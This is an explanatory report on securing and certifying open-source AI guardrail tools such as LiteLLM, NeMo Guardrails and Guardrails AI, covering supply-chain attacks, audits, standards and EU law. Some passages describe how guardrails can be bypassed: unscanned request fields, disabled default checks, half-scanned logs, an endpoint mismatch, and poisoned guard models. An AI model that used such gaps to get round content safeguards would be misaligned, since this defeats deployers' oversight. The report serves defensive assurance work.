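# Assurance of open-source AI guardrail software: audits, dependency checks and vulnerability monitoring

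## What open-source guardrail software is and how it can fail

Guardrail software checks an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions against rules, and blocks, changes or flags whatever breaks them. A bank might use it to keep card numbers out of the prompts its staff send to an outside model, and a shop might use it to stop its customer-service chatbot from discussing politics. Much of this software is open source, so anyone may read, change and run the code. The maintainer is the person or company that develops an open-source project and publishes its releases. The deployer is the organisation that runs the guardrail in its own systems. Open-source licences normally come without a warranty, so the deployer has to find out whether the tool can be trusted.

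Assurance is evidence that a tool is secure and does what its maintainer claims, and someone has to gather that evidence and keep it current. Guardrails need more assurance than most small software components because they process much of what users type and models answer, and often run in the same environment as the keys to an organisation's AI services. A bad guardrail can therefore leave a deployer worse off than having none.

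### One request from application to log

Suppose an employee asks an internal assistant to summarise a customer's complaint. The application builds a prompt from the question, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the text of the complaint and whatever its tools return. Some deployers call the guardrail at this point, as a library inside the application. It can then read the prompt and everything else that the application's process can read, which may include credentials. In May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the guardrails-ai package. The advisory (a notice that gives the affected versions and the remedy) in the vulnerability database of NIST, the US standards institute, instructs affected users to replace their GitHub tokens, cloud keys, package registry tokens and API keys.

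Other deployers send the prompt to an AI gateway, a server through which an organisation routes its calls to AI models. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway to more than 100 model providers, according to *litellm 1.110.4* (2026) by BerriAI, the company that maintains it. The application identifies itself with a virtual key that the gateway issues. The gateway keeps the real keys, at least one for each provider, and its own master key. The sample configuration file in LiteLLM's setup guide, *Guardrails*, refers to both the OpenAI key and the keys of several guardrail vendors. Guardrail code that runs inside the gateway's process can access all these keys.

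The input check comes next. In LiteLLM's `pre_call` mode, the guardrail finishes before the gateway contacts the model. In `during_call` mode, the check and the model call run in parallel, and the gateway holds back the answer until the check is complete. This saves time, but the model provider may already have the text by then, which is too late if the check was meant to keep personal data inside the company. If the check is a vendor's hosted service, the vendor also receives the prompt, but it doesn't need the model provider's key.

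A guardrail's settings determine how much of the prompt it reads. A deployer can exempt system messages and tool results from the scan, although tool results are an obvious route for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a document or web page. Some gaps are unintended. On its page about the guardrail service Lakera, LiteLLM reports a test of version 1.110.3 in which flagged text that appeared only in the request's `instructions` field reached the model provider.

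The provider then receives whatever passed, together with its own key. The guardrail cannot inspect what happens inside the model. It next runs at the output check (`post_call`), where it has both the request and the answer. The Lakera integration reads the assistant's text in an ordinary chat completion, but not in the native response formats of OpenAI's Responses interface or Anthropic's Messages interface. A team that moves its application from one interface to another could therefore lose the output check without changing a guardrail setting.

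The last component is the log. LiteLLM has a `logging_only` mode that scans requests and answers after the call and never blocks anything, which suits a deployer who wants to try a guardrail out first. By default, though, if the scan of the request returns a verdict that would have blocked it, the gateway doesn't scan the answer, so the conversations of most interest are only half scanned unless the deployer changes the setting. Logs can also expose secrets. In a March 2026 incident report, LiteLLM said that when a custom guardrail returned the whole request as its result, the gateway could copy the request's headers, including API keys in plain text, into spending logs and monitoring traces. Anyone with access to the monitoring system could read the keys there.

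### The kinds of tool

A rule framework lets the deployer set rules for what an application may do, and runs checks to enforce them. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* has five types of check, which NVIDIA calls rails. Input and output rails work as above. Retrieval rails filter documents before they enter the prompt, execution rails check the inputs and outputs of the model's tools, and dialog rails steer the conversation's next step. The download statistics in pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails* list the latest version as 0.25.0, dated 19 November 2026, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Not all deployers keep up with new versions. Version 0.21.0 still made up 15.5% of the last quarter's downloads, though that count includes automated builds.

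Guardrails AI, a framework from the company of the same name, builds its checks from validators. According to Guardrails AI, each validator measures one specific risk, such as toxic language or a competitor's name, and the deployer combines several into a guard and decides what happens when one fails. The code is licensed under Apache 2.0. In its package rating *guardrails-ai*, the security company Snyk judged the project's maintenance healthy in June 2026, when 0.10.2 was the newest version. Snyk also counted ten or fewer contributors and listed a high-severity code injection flaw as affecting every version. Version 0.11.0 has since been released.

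Guardrail software uses guard models for decisions that fixed rules cannot handle. A guard model is a trained classifier, often a small language model, that labels text as allowed or not allowed. One example is Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3, a multilingual model that NVIDIA's framework has supported since version 0.20.0, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. NVIDIA offers its Nemotron Safety Guard models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A deployer that has the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) can run the classifier on its own hardware and test it with as many prompts as it likes. The weights have their own licence terms, which the deployer has to read separately from the framework's.

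AI gateways such as LiteLLM mostly call guardrails built by others, though LiteLLM also has its own content filter. BerriAI released version 1.110.4 of LiteLLM on 25 November 2026. It published more than fifty versions, including pre-releases, between 4 and 25 November. The project is actively maintained, but a review of any one version goes out of date within days. The code is under the MIT licence except for the `enterprise/` directory, for which Berri AI's *LICENSE* (2023) refers to separate terms.

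Testing tools do not need to run in the path of live requests. In NeMo Guardrails, the command `nemoguardrails evaluate` runs evaluation tasks for moderation, fact-checking, hallucination and staying on topic. Snowglobe, a product of Guardrails AI, tests chatbots before launch by simulating long conversations with users who have varied personas. Teams can export the scenarios as evaluation datasets, according to AI Engineer's company profile *Guardrails AI*.

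Projects can also stop being maintained. LLM Guard, a popular open-source toolkit with more than 35 scanners, became read-only on 9 July 2026. The install command still works, so a deployer who doesn't watch the repository may not notice. In *LLM Guard Is Archived*, Ben points out that the project will release no more security patches and that its scanner for leaked passwords and keys will not be updated to recognise new formats. Ben writes for Grepture, a vendor that sells a replacement, but both points hold regardless.

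A guardrail tool can have open-source code while other parts of it are closed. A guard model's maintainer may publish the weights and keep the training data private. An open-source gateway may pass every prompt to a detector whose code only the vendor can read. Hosted services are the least certain part, because their operator can shut them down. Guardrails AI used to run the models behind some of its validators on its own servers. Its *Migrating to 0.11.0* announced that those servers would shut down on 6 August 2026 (AI Engineer's later profile gives 25 August) and told users to run the models locally or host an endpoint themselves. The framework's code stayed open, but deployers who had relied on the servers had to rebuild part of their system. The supplier may also be a different company from the maintainer. Red Hat includes NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails in its OpenShift AI platform and, according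 to Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, customers need no subscription with NVIDIA.

### The parts that need assurance

A working guardrail relies on the tool's own code, its dependencies, its rules and validators, the release pipeline that produced it, the deployer's configuration and often model weights. A fault in any one of these can make the guardrail fail, even if the others are sound.

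The most familiar failures are faults in a tool's own code. In 2026 a researcher reported through LiteLLM's bug bounty programme that the gateway's API key check was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into ordinary input. LiteLLM fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42208, in version 1.83.7. A CVE identifier is a public label for one known vulnerability, which lets people match advisories across databases.

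A dependency is a package that another package needs. It is transitive when only another dependency needs it, and a deployer may not know it is there. Guardrails AI depends on LiteLLM, so the two tools share some weaknesses. The security scan *guardrails-ai/guardrails* (2026), from the AI PatchLab project, found that on 19 May 2026 Guardrails AI accepted only LiteLLM versions below 1.82.6. Seven published advisories applied to versions in that range, and the limit excluded the versions with the fixes. A scan of Guardrails AI's source code alone would have missed all seven.

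New model weights can change a guardrail's behaviour even if the surrounding code stays the same. The framework has to parse the guard model's output, and a new model may use a different format. Version 0.24.1 of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails included a fix so that its content-safety rails could parse responses from Nemotron 3.5.

Many guardrail rules are programs. A NeMo Guardrails configuration folder, for example, normally contains Python files next to the rules. In versions 0.2.9 up to 0.5.10 of Guardrails AI, a user who loaded a malicious XML file could run Python code hidden in it, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1432* (2026), an entry in an open-source vulnerability database. Validators that a deployer downloads separately carry the same risk. NIST's *CVE-2026-31233 Detail* (2026) describes how the installer in Guardrails AI versions through 0.6.7 fetched a manifest from the Guardrails Hub,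 the company's catalogue of validators, and ran whatever script the manifest specified. Anyone able to publish a malicious package there could run code on the machine of everyone who installed it.

The catalogue is also large and varied. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists 76 projects under the company's account, most of them validators. One checks that text is exactly two words long, another wraps the guard model Llama Guard, a third finds personal data with Microsoft's Presidio library, and a fourth sends addresses to Google Maps for validation. Approving the framework therefore gives very little assurance about the validators, each of which may bring in further packages, models or outside services.

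The release pipeline is the automated system that builds, tests, signs and publishes a new version. Reading the public source code carefully does not protect a deployer if an attacker controls this system, as happened to LiteLLM in October 2026.

Configuration is the one part that the deployer writes. NeMo Guardrails with no rails in its configuration forwards requests to the model. In LiteLLM, a guardrail runs only on requests that name it, unless the deployer sets `default_on` to true or attaches the guardrail through a key or policy. Another setting limits a guardrail to streamed answers, which arrive piece by piece, or to answers that arrive whole, leaving the other kind unscanned. None of these choices is a software defect, and no vulnerability database will list them.

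### Secure software and effective detection

Guardrail software's security is separate from its effectiveness. Security concerns what an attacker could do to or through the tool, such as stealing keys or running code. Effectiveness concerns how accurately the tool tells harmful items from harmless ones. It is measured by recall, the share of harmful items the guardrail catches, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags.

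A guardrail tool can be ineffective even when it has no security fault. Before version 0.24.0, NeMo Guardrails treated a content-safety check as successful when it could not parse the guard model's answer. Its endpoint for checking messages also returned a pass when the checks a caller had requested could not run. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list both corrections. Neither fault gave an attacker access to the deployer's systems or exposed a key, but a deployer with a genuine copy and up-to-date dependencies could still have let harmful text through. LiteLLM's logging bug, by contrast, compromised security without interrupting calls. The gateway wrote API keys into the logs, even though a guardrail could have returned the right verdict on every call.

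The usual forms of outside evidence mainly concern security. A security audit is a technical examination of code, design or infrastructure by people who did not build it. LiteLLM hired Veria Labs to do one after an attack in March 2026. Certification is an outside auditor's statement that an organisation's controls meet a standard. Buyers commonly count SOC 2 reports as certification, though they are strictly attestations. LiteLLM advertises its Enterprise edition as "SOC 2 Type II audited", and a report of that type covers how an organisation's controls worked over a period of months. The Enterprise edition is a licence key for the same gateway image that users of the free version run, and a SOC 2 report does not measure how many harmful prompts a guardrail on that gateway would stop.

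## Security and governance standards organisations apply

A deployer choosing a guardrail will encounter several voluntary standards besides SOC 2, which differ in scope. The OpenSSF Baseline and Scorecard apply to individual open-source projects. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework covers how an organisation develops software. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 cover a company's security controls, and ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework cover how an organisation manages AI. A supplier can therefore have excellent evidence about its company without having any about the package that a deployer installs.

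### The project: OpenSSF Baseline and Scorecard

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, publishes minimum requirements for open-source projects. The August 2026 version of its *Open Source Project Security Baseline* has 64 requirements at three levels. Level 1 has 24 requirements for projects of any size. Level 2 adds 19 for code projects with at least two maintainers and a small number of regular users, and Level 3 adds 21 for code projects with a large number of regular users. LiteLLM belongs at Level 3. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, counted about 92 million PyPI downloads of it in one month in autumn 2026.

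At Level 1, people must use multi-factor authentication to change sensitive parts of the repository, and automated build jobs that handle untrusted code must not have access to privileged credentials. At Level 2, maintainers must sign each release or list its cryptographic hashes in a signed manifest. They must also assess the most likely and damaging security problems in their software and give outsiders a private way to report vulnerabilities. At Level 3, a second person must approve every change to the main branch. Maintainers must also provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components and versions, with every compiled release, and automatically block changes that introduce malicious or vulnerable dependencies. They must tell users when a version will stop receiving security updates, which people still installing the archived LLM Guard need to know.

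Maintainers usually do the assessment themselves. On OpenSSF's badge website they answer the criteria one by one, and the project can then display a badge. A deployer can check many of the answers in the public repository, such as whether a security contact exists, but has to trust the maintainers on others, such as how they store their release credentials. Because versions differ, OpenSSF asks anyone who relies on the Baseline to state which version they mean. Earlier in 2026, the badge form still used criteria from October 2025, with wording from February 2026.

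Few buyers of guardrail software should expect a project to meet every control in the Open Source Project Security Baseline. Dozens of projects reached the Baseline during the 2026 Security Slam campaign, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members*. But in *What any project can learn from the Open Source Project Security Baseline*, the software developer trumant suspects that many of the companies that first backed OpenSSF don't rigorously follow every control in their own open-source projects.

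Scorecard, also from OpenSSF, needs no cooperation from the maintainer. It inspects a repository and scores it from 0 to 10 on each of 18 standard checks (a nineteenth is experimental). The checks include code review, signed releases, unfixed vulnerabilities, and whether the project pins its dependencies to exact versions. OpenSSF scans a million widely used projects every week and publishes the results, and anyone can run the tool on other projects.

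The overall score is an average weighted by risk. Critical checks have a weight of 10, high-risk checks 7.5, medium 5 and low 2.5:

overall score = sum of (weight × check score) ÷ sum of weights

The standard checks consist of one critical, eight high, five medium and four low, and their weights add up to 105. Suppose a project gets 0 on the critical check, which looks for dangerous patterns in its automated GitHub jobs, and 10 on everything else. Its overall score is 950 ÷ 105, or about 9.0. A deployer who reads only the total would think highly of the project, even though an outsider may be able to hijack its automation.

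OpenSSF similarly warns that readers can't tell from a total score which practices a project follows, and that the checks can produce false positives and false negatives. Some low marks are harmless. In April 2026, OpenSSF (2026) scored a new repository called setec at 5.4, with a 0 for maintenance because the repository was less than 90 days old. Scorecard also cannot check whether maintainers use two-factor authentication, because GitHub and GitLab keep that information private.

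Such signals do not guarantee safe releases, as the LiteLLM case shows. After the March 2026 attack, LiteLLM announced that it planned to adopt the OpenSSF criteria and had added Scorecard and Allstar, a related tool, to its GitHub account. On 12 October, according to Ecosyste.ms, its repository had a security policy, a Scorecard job and workflows that identified many third-party actions by exact commit hash, all of which Scorecard rewards. Nine days later, an attacker used the release pipeline to publish malware.

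Commercial health ratings use other formulas and can contradict one another. Around January 2026 Snyk rated version 0.19.0 of NeMo Guardrails 84 out of 100. The rating service depscope gave version 0.21.0 a 69 and the advice "use with caution". depscope's *litellm* rated version 1.83.8 of LiteLLM at 79 and called it safe to use. A few releases later depscope rated version 1.83.14 at 75 and told readers not to install it because of an advisory about malicious code in the package, although the same page gave LiteLLM full marks for security and listed no known vulnerabilities. The advisory apparently concerned the two March releases, which LiteLLM had since replaced. A deployer who sees such a score should open the advisory behind it and compare the affected versions with its own.

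### The development process: NIST SP 800-218 and 218A

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), published as SP 800-218, describes good practice for any organisation that produces software. Version 1.1 dates from February 2022, and NIST issued a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025. The practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. Each practice includes tasks with examples. Under PS.2, for instance, developers give users a way to verify that a release is intact.

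NIST doesn't certify anyone against the SSDF. A buyer usually receives the supplier's own statement that it follows the practices, and has to ask for supporting records. OpenSSF maps Baseline controls to SSDF practices. For example, it maps multi-factor authentication to parts of the preparation and protection groups. OpenSSF cautions that the two don't match exactly and that progress on one may not mean progress on the other.

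In July 2024 NIST published SP 800-218A, a generative AI profile that keeps the SSDF's structure and adds tasks for AI models. Under the profile, developers should protect model weights and training data from unauthorised access and changes. Before using the data, they should also check it for signs of poisoning, which means planting training examples that change how a model behaves. These tasks suit guard models well because a classifier trained on poisoned data could learn to let one kind of attack through while performing normally on everything else.

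The profile covers the development of models and their integration into other software, but not deployment or operation. It therefore doesn't address guardrails that a deployer forgot to switch on or that scan only half of the traffic.

### The company: SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant reports on a company's controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, as TechInformed explains in its account of the LiteLLM case. Every report includes security, and the company chooses whether to add the others.

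A SOC 2 Type 1 report gives an auditor's opinion on the design of an organisation's controls on one date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published one. According to its title, METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers only whether the security controls for a single platform were suitably designed "as of August 1, 2025". The report contains the auditor's opinion, a formal assertion by METR's management and a description of the platform.

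A Type 2 report adds tests of whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. The auditor tests samples. To check a rule that departing staff lose their access within a day, for example, the auditor might pick some of the people who left during the period and look up when the company closed their accounts. The report lists the tests and any exceptions, and an auditor can still give a favourable opinion despite some exceptions. A deployer should ask for the full report, because a website badge includes none of these details.

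The scope of an audit matters as much as the auditor's opinion. Langfuse, an open-source tool for monitoring AI applications, is also available as a paid hosted service, Langfuse Cloud. According to Langfuse's *SOC 2 Type II Compliance*, the audit covers Langfuse Cloud, and customers on the three higher plans can request the report. A team that runs the free code on its own servers is responsible for most of the controls that such an audit examines, including server access, backups and monitoring.

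ISO/IEC 27001 (current edition 2022) sets requirements for an information security management system, which is how an organisation identifies its security risks, chooses controls and reviews them. An annex lists 93 possible controls, including secure coding and the management of software suppliers, and the organisation records which ones it applies and why. An independent certification body then audits the system and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly checks. The certificate states the scope but gives no test results, so a buyer learns less from it than from a SOC 2 report unless the supplier also shares its list of controls.

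### The management of AI: ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. An organisation can obtain a certificate for how it develops, provides or uses AI systems. It has to assess how those systems could affect people, assign responsibilities, and define how it verifies and validates each system. The organisation sets its own targets, so a guardrail company could satisfy the standard with a documented process for measuring recall even if its product has poor recall.

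The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is free guidance and offers no certification. Version 1.0, published in January 2023, groups risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, whose suggested actions include adversarial testing for attacks such as prompt injection. Of these standards, the framework comes closest to addressing whether a guardrail works, because its measure function includes demonstrating how a system performs under conditions similar to its real use. But an organisation can say it follows the framework without any outside check.

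| Standard | Who assesses | What a deployer can obtain | Bearing on the guardrail's code | Bearing on detection quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Baseline | The project itself | Public answers and a badge | Requires review, tests and scans | None |
| OpenSSF Scorecard | An automated scan | Scores from 0 to 10 | Looks for known vulnerabilities and risky practices | None |
| NIST SSDF and 218A | Usually the supplier itself | A written statement | Practices for writing and testing code | Integrity of a guard model's training data |
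| SOC 2 | An independent accountant | A report, often under a confidentiality agreement | Controls over who changes the code | None in a security-only report |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body | A certificate and its scope | Controls over development, where these are in scope | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | A certificate and its scope | Controls over AI development | Requires a validation process with self-chosen targets |
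| NIST AI framework | The organisation itself | Its own records | Suggests security testing | Suggests measurement, without thresholds |

None of the seven standards sets a minimum recall or a maximum false positive rate, or requires an outsider to read the guardrail's code, as a security audit would. One of LiteLLM's published advisories describes a flaw that let users bypass two of its guardrails, one for banned keywords and one that calls Azure's content safety service. The cause was a mismatch in how the gateway labelled calls on some endpoints. An accountant sampling access rights or change approvals would have had no reason to notice the mismatch.

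### Delve and LiteLLM's certificates

When malware reached LiteLLM's releases in March 2026, the company listed SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications on its enterprise page. It offered the reports to customers on the enterprise plan. LiteLLM had obtained these certifications through Delve, a startup that used AI to prepare companies for audits. Apostol also reported this connection in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*.

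According to Strike Graph's *The Mercor Breach Exposed Silicon Valley's Fragile AI Supply Chain*, Delve promised to cut certification from months to days and charged as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a bundle of SOC 2, ISO 27001 and compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Delve claimed more than 1,700 customers, and investors had valued it at $300 million in July 2025. Strike Graph also sells compliance services, so it has an interest in the story.

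On 18 or 19 March, an anonymous author using the name DeepDelver, who claimed to work for a former client, published a post describing Delve's business as fake compliance. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026) summarised the allegation that Delve misled customers about their compliance by generating fake data and using auditors who approved reports without real scrutiny. On 20 March, Delve denied conducting audits or issuing fake reports, saying that independent licensed auditors issued all final reports and that customers could bring their own auditor or pick one from its network.

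On 24 March, an attacker uploaded two malicious LiteLLM versions to PyPI, where they remained for about 40 minutes. The same day, the compliance company Delve offered its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. TechCrunch connected the two stories on 26 March. Four days later, LiteLLM's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would seek new SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications. Vanta is another compliance company. Dholakia promised independent auditors and did not mention Delve in the post.

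The quality of LiteLLM's old certificates remains unsettled. DeepDelver's accusations were about how Delve treated its customers in general, and they don't establish that anyone invented evidence about LiteLLM. Delve's answer doesn't clear the reports either, because it shifts the question to the auditors, some of whom were accused of approving whatever they received.

LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* said that an independent auditor had validated the company's new report and that the report completed the recertification announced in March. The March plan had also included ISO 27001, which this post did not mention. In late November, LiteLLM's compliance posts still reported no completed ISO 27001 certification, and the answers for buyers in its *Data Privacy and Security* listed only SOC 2 Type 2.

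The new report almost certainly did not cover the compromise of 21 October 2026. A Type 2 report can only cover a period that has already ended, and LiteLLM's announcement was online by 8 September, six weeks before the attack. The announcement did not give the audit period. If the auditor began observing LiteLLM's controls only after the earlier announcement of 30 March, the period was also short, at a little over five months at most. The exact dates will be in the report, and a buyer should check them before reading the rest.

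### How far the defence of certification holds

TechCrunch's report on the March attack gave the standard defence of certifications, which is that they are meant to show that a company has strong policies to limit the chance of such an incident, but can't keep malware out by themselves. Auditors sample controls over a past period, and they don't guarantee that a control that worked in every sampled case will still work the following week.

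An organisation can be breached even if its security certificate is accurate. The March attack on LiteLLM began with a compromised release of Trivy, a security scanner made by another company. A careful organisation could have used the same scanner.

The defence is weaker given the three conditions that LiteLLM itself said made the damage worse: a shared build environment, permanent release credentials stored in environment variables, and a Trivy dependency that the pipeline did not pin to a specific version. These were standing arrangements, so an auditor who examined the pipeline while they were in place could have seen them on any day, without relying on a lucky sample. SOC 2 also has a vendor management criterion, CC 9.2, which AICPA guidance describes as a way to report that a company's vendor management isn't working properly.

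One possible explanation is that the release pipeline was outside the audited system. Alternatively, the conditions may have arisen after the audit period, the auditor may have seen and accepted them, or the evidence may not have matched what LiteLLM's engineers were doing. The full report would narrow this down, but the badge on the enterprise page could not. The official Docker image and LiteLLM's cloud service were not affected by the March attack, so a report on the cloud service alone could have been accurate but irrelevant to someone who installed the package from PyPI.

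Sampling is also informative to a buyer only if the samples are genuine, so the allegations against Delve are more serious for certification than the malware was. AICPA expects accountants who do this work to be independent in fact and in appearance. A buyer can check which firm signed a report, who chose and paid it, and whether it is licensed, without deciding whether DeepDelver was right.

The October incident is a clearer test, because by then LiteLLM had replaced its compliance provider, brought in an independent auditor and rebuilt its pipeline. That pipeline nevertheless built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. The new auditor may have done everything correctly. If so, the defence still holds, but only because it sets such a low standard for the report. A sound SOC 2 report is evidence that a company has run its controls consistently in the past, which is useful to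 know about a supplier that will hold an organisation's data, but it is poor evidence that a newly released package is safe to install.

LiteLLM's next Type 2 report should cover the October compromise if it falls within the report's period and scope. AICPA's criteria require a company's system description to disclose incidents that resulted from ineffective controls or that caused a significant failure to meet its commitments. But LiteLLM could describe its system narrowly. It said that customers on its private enterprise release were not affected in October, and if it limited the report to that release and the cloud service, it might not have to discuss the public package.

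### What buyers demand

Under the standards, organisations should look closely at the open-source components they use. The SSDF, for example, advises developers to check whether a component is well secured before they reuse it and to keep checking afterwards. The demands made of guardrail suppliers, however, are mostly about the company rather than the components in its software. LLM Gateway, which sells a product similar to LiteLLM's, says that many large companies won't let a supplier handle their live data until it can show an up-to-date SOC 2 Type II report. LLM Gateway made this claim while advertising its own new report, and it gives no figure for how many buyers insist on one.

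LiteLLM's prepared answers for security reviews cover whether an auditor has examined the company, whether it has a system for managing information security, and whether it logs key events, handles incidents, scans for vulnerabilities and accepts vulnerability reports. They do not cover an SBOM, a Baseline level, proof of how LiteLLM built a release, or the share of harmful prompts that its guardrails catch. Suppliers write such pages to save time on the questions they hear most, so buyers probably tend not to ask about these omitted items.

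Questions like these are also useful only if there is a vendor to answer them. A team that installs a free package has no contract, often has no right to see the SOC 2 report, and can't require anyone to fill in its questionnaire. The team can still read the project's Baseline answers and run Scorecard itself.

From 2022, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to collect statements from software producers that they followed secure development practices drawn from the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). The standard form excluded open-source software that an agency obtained freely and directly, as well as open-source components inside a purchased product. In January 2026, the office withdrew the requirement and left each agency to decide what assurance to ask for.

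## What the law requires of maintainers, suppliers and deployers

As the US government withdrew its common requirement for software suppliers, the European Union introduced a much broader one. Since September 2026, companies that sell software in the EU have had to report some attacks to the authorities, and from 11 December 2027 they must also meet legal security requirements. Each party's obligations depend mainly on whether it earns money from the software.

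Suppose a volunteer writes a library that finds card numbers in prompts and publishes it for free on PyPI. A foundation hosts the code and steers the project. A company sells a customer-service assistant that includes the library, and a bank installs the assistant on its own servers. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", including software and connected devices, if somebody supplies them on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity.

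### The volunteer and the foundation

The volunteer has no duties under the Act, because it doesn't cover open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise. This remains true if the maker publishes regular releases or companies contribute code or money. Uploading the library to PyPI does not in itself put it on the market. Programmers who contribute code to somebody else's project have no duties either.

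The volunteer could lose this exemption by making money from the library. The Act's examples of commercial activity include charging more for technical support than it costs, using free software as a platform for selling other services, and taking donations above the project's costs to make a profit. Without the exemption, the volunteer would be a manufacturer, the Act's term for anyone who develops a product and markets it under their own name, even free of charge.

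Companies rather than volunteers maintain the best-known guardrail tools, so the exemption may not apply to them. BerriAI, for example, sells a licence key for the same LiteLLM image that users of the free version run. That looks like monetisation, and BerriAI is probably a manufacturer at least for the Enterprise edition. It is less clear whether BerriAI is also the manufacturer of the free package. The open-source licence alone doesn't determine this, and a national authority would have to decide.

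The foundation is an open-source software steward, which the Act defines as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. A steward must write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and give it to the authorities on request. It must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent that it takes part in development, and report serious incidents on the systems it provides for that development. Authorities cannot fine a steward for any breach of the Act.

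These duties begin in December 2027, so *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes the platform as open to stewards "once applicable". OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* points out that not every project needs a steward. If the volunteer worked without a foundation, nobody would have a legal duty to look after the library itself.

### The company that sells the product

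As the manufacturer, the company has by far the most obligations. Before selling the assistant, it must assess the security risks, design the product to deal with them, and remove known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must then document this work, declare that the product conforms, and apply the CE mark. Breaking the main requirements can cost it up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

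Most manufacturers can assess their own products. The Act requires stricter procedures for some categories, including firewalls and intrusion detection systems. It does not list AI guardrails, but a company that sells one as an "AI firewall" should check whether the product's core function puts it in a listed category. Makers of open-source products in these categories may still assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation.

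The company must also exercise due diligence on components, including free ones whose makers have no duties. The European Union's text suggests that manufacturers should consider one or more of four checks, depending on the risk: whether the component has a CE mark, whether it gets regular security updates, whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it, and what further security tests find. The volunteer's library will have no CE mark, which leaves the other three. In May 2026, a search of the databases would have found the seven advisories on LiteLLM, a dependency of Guardrails AI, if the person searching had looked up LiteLLM itself.

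The manufacturer's SBOM may not prompt that search, because the Act sets its minimum coverage at "the top-level dependencies". A company whose product contains Guardrails AI could meet this minimum by listing Guardrails AI and leaving out LiteLLM. But the company must handle vulnerabilities in every integrated component, so the minimum SBOM isn't enough to show everything it may have to fix. The company doesn't have to give its SBOM to customers, although the authorities can ask for it.

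When the company finds a vulnerability in the volunteer's library, it must tell the volunteer, fix the problem in its own product and share the code for any patch it writes. It must keep handling vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and normally has to provide security updates free of charge. These duties continue even if the maintainer stops work, so once the full Act applies, a company selling a product built on the archived LLM Guard would have to patch the toolkit itself or replace it.

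Software that changes every few days doesn't fit easily into rules about placing a product on the market. Most of the Act doesn't apply to products already on sale before 11 December 2027 until somebody substantially modifies them. A security fix normally doesn't count as a substantial modification, but a new feature can if it changes the product's purpose or increases the risk. LiteLLM released more than fifty versions in three weeks, and at that pace the exemption would probably not last long. A manufacturer that has released several substantially modified versions needs to fix only the latest, if users can move to it without paying for the new version or for changes to their systems.

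The European Commission published draft guidance on such questions in March 2026 and adopted the final version on 27 July, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance is not binding and did not change the duties or dates. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, an industry coalition welcomed the final text partly because it reduces the risk that routine security fixes will trigger disproportionate compliance work.

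### Reporting within 24 hours

Reporting is the one part of the manufacturer's duties that already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event through a platform run by ENISA, including for products they put on the market years ago. An actively exploited vulnerability is one that, on reliable evidence, a malicious actor has used in a system without its owner's permission. A severe incident is one that threatens the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains the procedure, and the Act sets these deadlines:

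| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the fuller notification |

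A manufacturer that learns of an attack at 9 a.m. on a Monday has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to send the early warning and until 9 a.m. on Thursday to send the fuller notification. Weekends count toward both deadlines. The manufacturer reports to a national computer security response team and to ENISA at the same time. It must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, explain how to protect themselves. Small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they do face fines for missing the later ones.

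The reporting duty began after the attacks on LiteLLM in March and guardrails-ai in May, but before LiteLLM's October compromise, in which the project's own release pipeline published the malicious version 1.107.0. The Act's definition of a severe incident covers malicious code in a product. If the free package counts as a product on the EU market, BerriAI had 24 hours from learning of the attack to send an early warning. Any company that had shipped the malicious version inside its own product in the EU would have had to file a report too. The Act doesn't require the authorities to publish these reports, so a deployer can't use the platform to find out who has filed one.

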